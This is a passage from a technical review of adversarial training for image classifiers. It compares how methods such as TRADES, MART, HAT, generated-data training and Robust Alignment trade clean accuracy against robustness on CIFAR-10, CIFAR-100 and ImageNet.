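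A model can also have high clean accuracy and poor robustness after adversarial training. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) constructs a classifier that is right on all ordinary inputs and has memorised the correct answer in a small region around each training example. It withstands every attack in training but fails when an attacker alters a new image. Since its clean accuracy is perfect, the difficulty of robust learning does not by itself explain why clean accuracy falls.

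Experiments show that networks generalise less well under adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained with PGD correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for an ordinary network. They then added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to discourage memorisation. On SVHN, this raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell slightly. These results support the claim that better training can recover part of the loss, though a shortage of data would produce the same gap between training and test images.

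More direct evidence comes from changing the attack during training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 images that an attack at a tenth of the usual limit could already push into another class. Weakening the training attack on those images alone improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore seem to lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness, which suggests that the training method, rather than the data, causes the loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues also prove that, in the example of Schmidt and colleagues, a number of unlabelled points that grows as $\sqrt d$ closes the gap between clean and robust learning.

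Adversarial training may also change more of the network than it needs to. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights in an image transformer accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating about that share of the weights gave clean accuracy 3.0 points higher and robust accuracy 2.8 points higher than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Clean accuracy also depends on the chosen weights, since setting them to zero in a trained network cut it from 85.0% to 29.8%.

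### A shift in the training distribution

Adding failures changes what the network practises on. If $P$ is the distribution of ordinary data, $Q$ is the distribution of failures and $\lambda$ is the share of failures in training, the network learns from the mixture

$$(1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\,Q$$

and training minimises $(1-\lambda)L_P(\theta) + \lambda L_Q(\theta)$, where $L_P$ and $L_Q$ are the average losses on the two kinds of data. If one setting of the weights minimises both, adding failures costs nothing at the optimum. Otherwise the best setting is a compromise, and a larger $\lambda$ moves it away from what suits ordinary data.

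Suppose a model has one adjustable number $\theta$, with $L_P = \theta^2$ and $L_Q = (\theta-1)^2$. The best value for the mixture is $\theta = \lambda$.

| Share of failures, $\lambda$ | Loss on ordinary data | Loss on failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first tenth of targeted data lowers the loss on failures a lot while barely raising the clean loss, because the clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum. In the same calculation, the last tenth raises the clean loss by 0.19 and lowers the loss on failures by only 0.01. The clean loss rises slowly at first in any model with smooth losses, although the point at which the increase becomes serious varies.

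A single setting may fail to suit both kinds of data for two reasons. The same input may need different answers in $P$ and $Q$, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which case no model, however large, can suit both. Or the answers may agree, but the model may be too simple to give all of them, like the straight line that could not pass through three points of $x^2$. Failures take capacity from ordinary data only in the second case. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Nakkiran (2019) argues that a classifier good at both can exist outside the set of functions a model can learn.

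The formula describes the exact minimum with unlimited data. In practice, training on failures can also teach a network something that applies to ordinary inputs, which may be why the car detector improved.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, tested the shift on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A medium-sized network, EfficientNet-B3, had a clean accuracy of 81.7% after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on attacked images. When the researchers trained it on attacked images first and clean ones afterwards, it reached 81.5%. With the same sequence, a larger network, EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% it reached with ordinary training.

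Xie and colleagues suspected that part of the drop in clean accuracy came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals by their mean and variance over a batch of images. When a batch mixes clean and attacked images, those statistics fit neither group. They gave each group its own normalisation layers and shared all the other weights, and EfficientNet-B7 then reached 85.2% accuracy. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones, as one would expect if small networks lack capacity.

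This is good evidence that mixing distributions can lower clean accuracy, but it does not show that one network can do well on both clean and attacked images. Xie and colleagues discarded the normalisation layers for attacked images before testing, and they trained with perturbation limits of 1/255 to 4/255, well below the usual 8/255.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) offer a theory about failures among real images. They call an image hard if networks often misclassify it during training. In their model, normal examples have a reliable feature, while hard ones have only weak features and a quirk that the network can memorise. They prove that adding hard examples to adversarial training lowers clean and robust accuracy on normal examples but raises clean accuracy on hard ones. By their formula, however, accuracy on normal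 examples falls only if the classifier adds a constant to its score. The classifier has little reason to learn such a constant, because the two classes in the model mirror each other.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 also limits how much the shift can explain. Removing the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. The hard images were therefore helping with ordinary inputs rather than taking capacity from them. The attack makes these images hard to learn from. After ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images, a network had a clean accuracy of 77.6%, almost as high as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was 19.9% for the network trained on the hardest images and 61.6% for the one trained on the easiest.

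### Which remedies each explanation predicts

| Cause of the loss | More data | A larger network | True labels at failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | No help | No help | Remove the conflict by changing the answer required under attack |
| Too little data | Helps | No help by itself | Not enough |
| Weak training method | Helps in part | Helps if training can make use of it | Not enough |
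| Shifted distribution | Little help if capacity is short | Helps | Help where the kept labels were wrong |

Evidence on network size suggests that limited capacity is one cause. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with a strong penalty for unstable answers. Compared with ordinary training, the smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.5%, while the larger network's went from 99.5% to 99.6%. In the study by Xie and colleagues, larger ImageNet networks also gained more from training on attacked images.

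Better labels have a smaller effect. Dong and colleagues' softened labels recovered only 1.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but these labels were estimates of the true probabilities, so using the true probabilities could recover more.

Studies disagree about whether more training data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the loss shrank as the training set grew. Both patterns are possible in theory. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) gives cases in which extra data widens the difference between robust and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that the loss remains even with unlimited data if the attack is strong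 enough to change the true answer. With a weaker attack, the loss first grows with the training set and later shrinks to nothing. A developer who measures the loss at only one or two dataset sizes therefore cannot tell whether more data would remove it.

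## How large the accuracy cost is

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom its accuracy after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated the accuracy lost to adversarial training for 186 published image classifiers. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the attack, though the top figure is probably too high. Newer networks lose less, especially on CIFAR-10. Much of that improvement came from enlarging the training sets with generated images that were not selected for difficulty.

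### Choosing what to compare with

The 186 networks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. They fall into four groups by dataset and threat model. Three groups have an ℓ∞ limit, which lets the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth has an ℓ2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of squared changes across the whole image at 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that allows only about 2.3/255 per value, so this attack is weaker.

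Bunzel subtracts a reference accuracy from each network's clean accuracy. Two of the references are the best ordinary classifier and the median classifier on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The third is an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody has published a figure for that architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

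| Dataset and limit | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) |
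| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) |

The measured accuracy loss can double depending on which ordinary classifier a robust network is compared with. On ImageNet, the same 30 robust networks are on average 17.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier but only 8.5 points behind ordinary networks of their own design. The smaller figure applies to a developer who has already settled on an architecture, and the larger one to someone free to use any classifier, who would give up the best ordinary one by choosing a robust network. Bunzel also compared each network with the best classifier published by the same year, but this changed the averages by little more than a tenth of a point because the accuracy records are several years old.

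On CIFAR-10, a 7.6-point drop in accuracy means a typical robust network misclassifies about 12 in 100 ordinary images instead of 4 or 5.

Bunzel reports only two networks that beat their matched baseline, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit and one by 0.39 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* also describes a third, with a gain of 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit. Both CIFAR-10 gains come from comparisons between different architectures. In the 0.17-point case, the robust network is a WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, 16 times the basic width) and the baseline is a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. An ordinary network of the larger size might well do better than either. The ImageNet comparison uses the same architecture for both networks, but for many of the ImageNet baselines Bunzel used a software library's original weights instead of its newer, better-trained ones.

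### Problems with the baselines

The CIFAR-100 average seems to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its baseline. That makes the baseline 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes instead of a hundred. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, 5.6 points above the robust network. The same-architecture average of 14.0 points avoids this problem, but it covers only ten networks.

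Of the 184 networks that Bunzel matched to a baseline, 94 were paired with one of similar but not identical architecture. All the baselines come from other people's papers and software, so the two networks in a pair may also differ in training length, data and method. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group, for example, used extra training data. Training both versions of each network under the same conditions would remove these differences, and Bunzel recommends this as future work. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

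The averages combine old and new networks, none published after 2024. Mean clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group was 84.6% for networks published in 2020 and 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 60.3% to 77.4% over the same years. A developer who starts from a recent method should therefore expect a smaller loss of accuracy than these averages.

### Adding generated images

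If a shortage of data causes part of the loss, extra images should reduce it. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) made extra images with a diffusion model trained only on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They labelled the new images with an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training, then did adversarial training on both sets. With 100 million generated images, a network reached 88.7% clean and 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 57.1% for the best earlier network of the same architecture trained without extra data.

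With a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 92.9% to 94.2% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 60.9% to 60.5%, while robust accuracy rose by 3.5 points.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. They reached 93.3% clean and 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 million images, half as many as before. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the network (a WideResNet-28-10) and the amount of training fixed.

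| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% |

Half a million images brought most of the benefit, but the gains levelled off partly because training was short. Each network processed only about 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so most of the largest set went unused. With 20 million images and six times as much training, the same architecture reached 92.6% and 67.3%.

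Generated images also narrow the accuracy gap because they help adversarially trained networks much more than ordinary ones. Bayat and Rish (2024), in *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data*, found that such images significantly benefited adversarial training but not ordinary training.

Almost none of this data was chosen to target a model's failures. Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the one million that an ordinary classifier scored highest. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes these as the most confidently classified images, which makes the selection the opposite of a search for failures. Gowal and colleagues' method provably works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the generator must not produce images that fool the labelling classifier, since those would enter the training set with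 wrong labels. Adversarial training still attacks every generated image, so each batch contains fresh failure points, but the images it starts from are ordinary.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further this approach could go. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted their results with formulas such as

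$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces $E$. This version assumes the generated images are perfect, and the full formula corrects for their quality.

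The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. The largest network Bartoldson and colleagues trained used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extends far beyond anything they could check.

That network reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher than in the best result of Wang and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher. Part of the gain came from dividing the computation better between network size and data. For instance, a network with 79 million weights had about one point more robust accuracy than the earlier network, which had 267 million, and almost the same clean accuracy.

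The ceiling may come partly from the test. The best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed these images to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They counted an image as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network on 39% of the invalid images.

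If people classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%. The sample was only three people from the research team, and the attack targeted the network, so these figures don't show how well people would resist an attack designed for them. They do suggest that the usual limit of 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show, as Tramèr and colleagues found with larger changes to MNIST digits. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce such images. If so, some training images keep labels that no longer match what they show, which could further lower accuracy on unattacked images.

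More data improves robustness less when training is mostly ordinary. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on attacks that make visible changes, such as masks, corruptions and shifts in artistic style. The attacks' success rate was only 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

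### Learning from a diffusion model's features

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used the diffusion model as a teacher as well as a source of images. They gave it a slightly noisy copy of each training image and recorded its internal activations. The classifier received the attacked version of the same image, and a small extra network converted its activations into a form comparable with the diffusion model's. An added loss term pushed the two sets closer together. The diffusion model isn't used after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

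The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy without and with this added term.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |
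| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% → 69.85% | 35.72% → 36.27% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% → 74.53% | 49.40% → 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% |

Both kinds of accuracy rose in every case, so some of the loss in clean accuracy that remained after adding generated images was avoidable. But the method's benefit seems to overlap with that of generated data. On CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points without generated images and 0.8 points with 50 million, although the architectures differ. On ImageNet, with the same architecture, the gain was 2.6 points without generated images and 1.9 with them.

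Huang and colleagues also tried a teacher of the same design that was trained to classify noisy images rather than remove the noise. With one million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.6%, lower than with no teacher. Learning to generate images therefore seems to produce features that learning to classify them does not.

Their best network is about as accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images as the ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But ordinary classifiers have improved too, and the best one in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5%.

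### Targeted and random images at equal size

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) compares searching for difficult images with generating images at random, using the same number of extra images in each case.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Run every extra image through it and record the activations in the layer before the output.
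3. Sort these activations into clusters.
4. For each image, measure the distance to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. Distances of 3.0 and 3.1 mark a borderline image, while 1.0 and 5.0 mark an easy one.
5. Take some images with the smallest differences and fill the rest of the set with others.

Adversarial training uses the original training set plus the selected images. The real photographs come from a pool of 500,000 and the generated ones from a pool of a million. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second.

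| Share of the pool added | Real, random | Real, selected | Generated, random | Generated, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.2 / 49.8 | 85.6 / 52.9 | 83.3 / 49.6 | 85.9 / 52.5 |
| 10% | 85.2 / 52.4 | 87.2 / 55.3 | 85.0 / 52.6 | 86.1 / 55.8 |
| 20% | 87.1 / 54.2 | 88.7 / 57.8 | 85.4 / 54.2 | 85.5 / 57.2 |
| All | 89.7 / 58.6 | | 85.7 / 58.4 | |

Selecting borderline images raised robust accuracy by about 3 points at every size and never lowered clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by 1.3 to 2.6 points, again without lowering clean accuracy. Selection didn't beat using the whole CIFAR-10 pool. Its main benefit was speed, since training on a selected fifth of the generated images took 15 hours instead of 57.

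These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, whose ten rules for picking informative images did worse than random choice. The difference may be due to the other images used in training. Guo and colleagues' rules picked nearly every image used for training, while Ghosh and colleagues kept all 50,000 original photographs and added a mixture of borderline and other generated images. When they added a fifth of the generated pool, robust accuracy was highest with 40% of the added images borderline. They tuned this proportion for their own rule, which may have given it a slight advantage over random choice.

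A better generator mattered more for clean accuracy than selection did. With a million images and the same architecture, clean accuracy was 85.7% with the older diffusion model that Ghosh and colleagues used and 91.1% with the newer one that Wang and colleagues used, though other training details also differed.

### The most robust networks

When Bunzel compiled the comparison in July 2026, the leading network in every group used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a network's internal features sparser after training.

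| Dataset and limit | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

A less robust network is sometimes the better choice because it is more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues' best network has about 3 points lower robust accuracy than the most robust network, but 1.5 points higher clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ group, at 95.2%.

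Training on failure points also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Outside image classification, clean error fell for power-grid surrogates and models of liquid water, and for surrogates of Burgers' equation with some ways of mixing the data. The car detector similarly improved on ordinary road scenes.

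## Balancing the two goals inside the training loss

A developer can also recover clean accuracy without adding data, by changing how strongly each failure point counts in training. The simplest method uses one number to set the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and later methods adjust the weight, the attack or the label for each example. Most of these methods have better results than ordinary adversarial training, but some of the improvements come only from choosing a different balance.

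### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already be wrong about the original, or it may be right about the original but change its answer under attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is another name for clean error. Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a class boundary for the attack to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part:

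$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network gives for $x$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\beta$ sets how much a change in the prediction counts. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$.) The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has only the loss on the altered image, so it has no such weight to adjust.

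Suppose that two networks look at the same panda photograph, with "gibbon" as the only other class. The probabilities are invented.

| | Panda, original | Panda, attacked | Ordinary loss | KL | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Network A is more confident than network B about the original image, but under attack A labels it "gibbon" while B still labels it "panda". With $\beta = 1$, A has the lower loss, so training favours networks like it. B has the lower loss once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.1, and by a wide margin at $\beta = 6$.

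Real networks behave the same way. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered a wide network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised its robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. Natural error rose from 11.4% to 15.1%, while boundary error fell from 39.5% to 28.3%.

### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with ten values of $\beta$. Five of them are enough to show the pattern.

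| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as $\beta$ grows. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8, while increasing it from 3 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

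A new method moves along the curve if some value of $\beta$ would have given the same clean and robust accuracy. It shifts the curve if it gives higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, or the reverse. The best way to tell is to train both methods at several settings, with the same network, data, training length and attack, and compare their curves. Most papers report one setting per method. If the new method beats the baseline on both measures, that is encouraging, but a better choice of $\beta$ might have beaten that baseline too.

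Some papers average clean and robust accuracy, but a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a better method. In the table, the average rises by 0.9 points from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 3$, although the method is the same.

TRADES probably improves the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy a little. With $\beta = 1$, its wide network beat the one by Mądry and colleagues by 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 2.1 in robust accuracy. Later comparisons are less clear. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues with ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, TRADES with a weight of 6 only struck a different balance, with 79.7% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

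### Changing the weight of each example

The second term of TRADES applies equally to images the network gets wrong, where it encourages the network to give the same wrong answer under attack. MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, treats these images differently. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment that motivated MART. A network trained with PGD misclassified 13% of its training images. Leaving those images unaltered in a new training run greatly reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images unaltered had little effect on it.

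MART therefore multiplies the KL term by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class for the original image. For a panda image, the weight is 0.2 if the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.8, and 0.7 if it gives 0.3. MART also replaces the ordinary loss with a loss on the attacked image that also penalizes the most likely wrong class.

In the ResNet-18 tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, MART had 1.8 points higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack both scored 46.7%, but MART's clean accuracy was 5.0 points lower, so its trade-off was worse. MART improved robustness more on an image transformer in Wang, Ding and Wang's study of sparse fine-tuning, where it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 41.2% to 44.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 75.9%.

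*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from a different idea, that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 hardly reached zero error on attacked training images within 100 passes through the data. If capacity is scarce, training should spend it on images near a class boundary. The method estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps, $\kappa$, that it survives out of a maximum $K$. The weight of the image is

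$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that survives three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that survives seven has 0.02, so the first counts about 55 times as much. Training starts with equal weights because the distances mean little before the network has learned a sensible boundary.

At first this looked like a large improvement on CIFAR-10. But Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, attacked the network again, multiplying its raw class scores by 10 inside the attack. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change, but the gradients that PGD follows do.

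| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under twenty-step PGD | Under rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.6% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.2% | 46.8% | 68.6% |
| Geometry-aware reweighting | 85.5% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

Rescaling weakened the attack on the first two networks but strengthened it on the third, the reweighted one, whose robust accuracy is therefore at most 43.9%, below the other two. Hitaj and colleagues conclude that the weighting had hidden useful gradients from the standard attack. Running PGD for 200 steps had not exposed the problem, so adding steps to the same attack is a poor check. Robust accuracy is even lower under AutoAttack, at 37.7% with 78.7% clean accuracy, as listed by Wang, Ye and colleagues for the method on a ResNet-18 variant.

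### Changing the label

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains that training on attacked images can push the boundary further from an image than the attack limit requires. If the boundary moves too far from the pandas, some ordinary gibbons end up on the wrong side. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, addresses this side effect.

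HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss to hold the boundary back. *HALO* (2025) gives the rule in two parts:

$$\tilde x = x + 2\delta, \qquad \tilde y = \text{the answer of an ordinary network at } x + \delta$$

Suppose an attack changes each pixel of a panda photograph by 8, and an ordinarily trained network then answers "gibbon". HAT doubles the change to 16 and labels this helper image "gibbon". The network in training must still answer "panda" at 8, so the boundary has to fall somewhere between 8 and 16. The helper's label is wrong in the sense that a person would probably still see a panda, but its purpose is only to limit how far the boundary moves.

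*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT had 84.9% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. For the same architecture, Wang, Ye and colleagues report lower figures for both TRADES and ordinary adversarial training, by at least 2.0 points on clean accuracy and 1.5 on robust accuracy. This suggests that HAT improves the trade-off, though the training details may differ between papers. On CIFAR-100, HAT had 2.6 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training but 1.3 points lower robust accuracy, which may only reflect a different balance between the two goals.

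### Changing the strength of the attack

Friendly adversarial training, introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later. Ordinary adversarial training runs every step and may move the image far past the network's decision boundary. An image just past the boundary still shows where the network fails, but correcting it requires a smaller change to the network.

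In the table above, friendly training has 1.6 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and the same robust accuracy under standard PGD. This improves on that baseline's trade-off but does not reach the best curve then available. TRADES with $\beta = 1$ did better on both measures, with 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on a similar network under a similar attack.

Other methods give each image its own attack limit. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one of them, instance-adaptive training, which attacks only the images that the network already classifies correctly and trains on the others unaltered. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes two more. MMA adapts the limit to estimate each image's distance from the boundary and then increases that distance, while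 DAAT sets the limit using an ordinarily trained network. All three avoid requiring the same margin around every image, which may be impossible to achieve for images close to another class.

MMA seems to give up a lot of robust accuracy for a small gain in clean accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues list it at 85.5% clean and 37.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% and 49.9% for ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights. MMA is therefore 2.0 points higher on clean accuracy but 12.7 points lower on robust accuracy. On the TRADES curve, raising clean accuracy from 83.8% to 87.0% lowered robust accuracy by only 5.0 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from several papers, but a large loss would fit the MART experiment, in which training on misclassified images without attacking them, as MMA does, was harmful.

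### Robust Alignment

Geometry-aware reweighting gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the training loss. Robust Alignment, an April 2026 method from Wang, Ye and colleagues, instead attacks those images at only a tenth of the usual limit, because their experiments had shown that weakening the attack on them barely reduces robustness.

The method also has a second loss term, which applies to two randomly cropped or flipped copies of the same photograph.

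1. Attack both copies.
2. Blend the two attacked copies into one image, for example half and half.
3. Compare the network's prediction for the blend with the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. If those give "panda" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the target is 0.8.

The aim is for the prediction to change smoothly as the image changes, instead of staying fixed until it suddenly flips.

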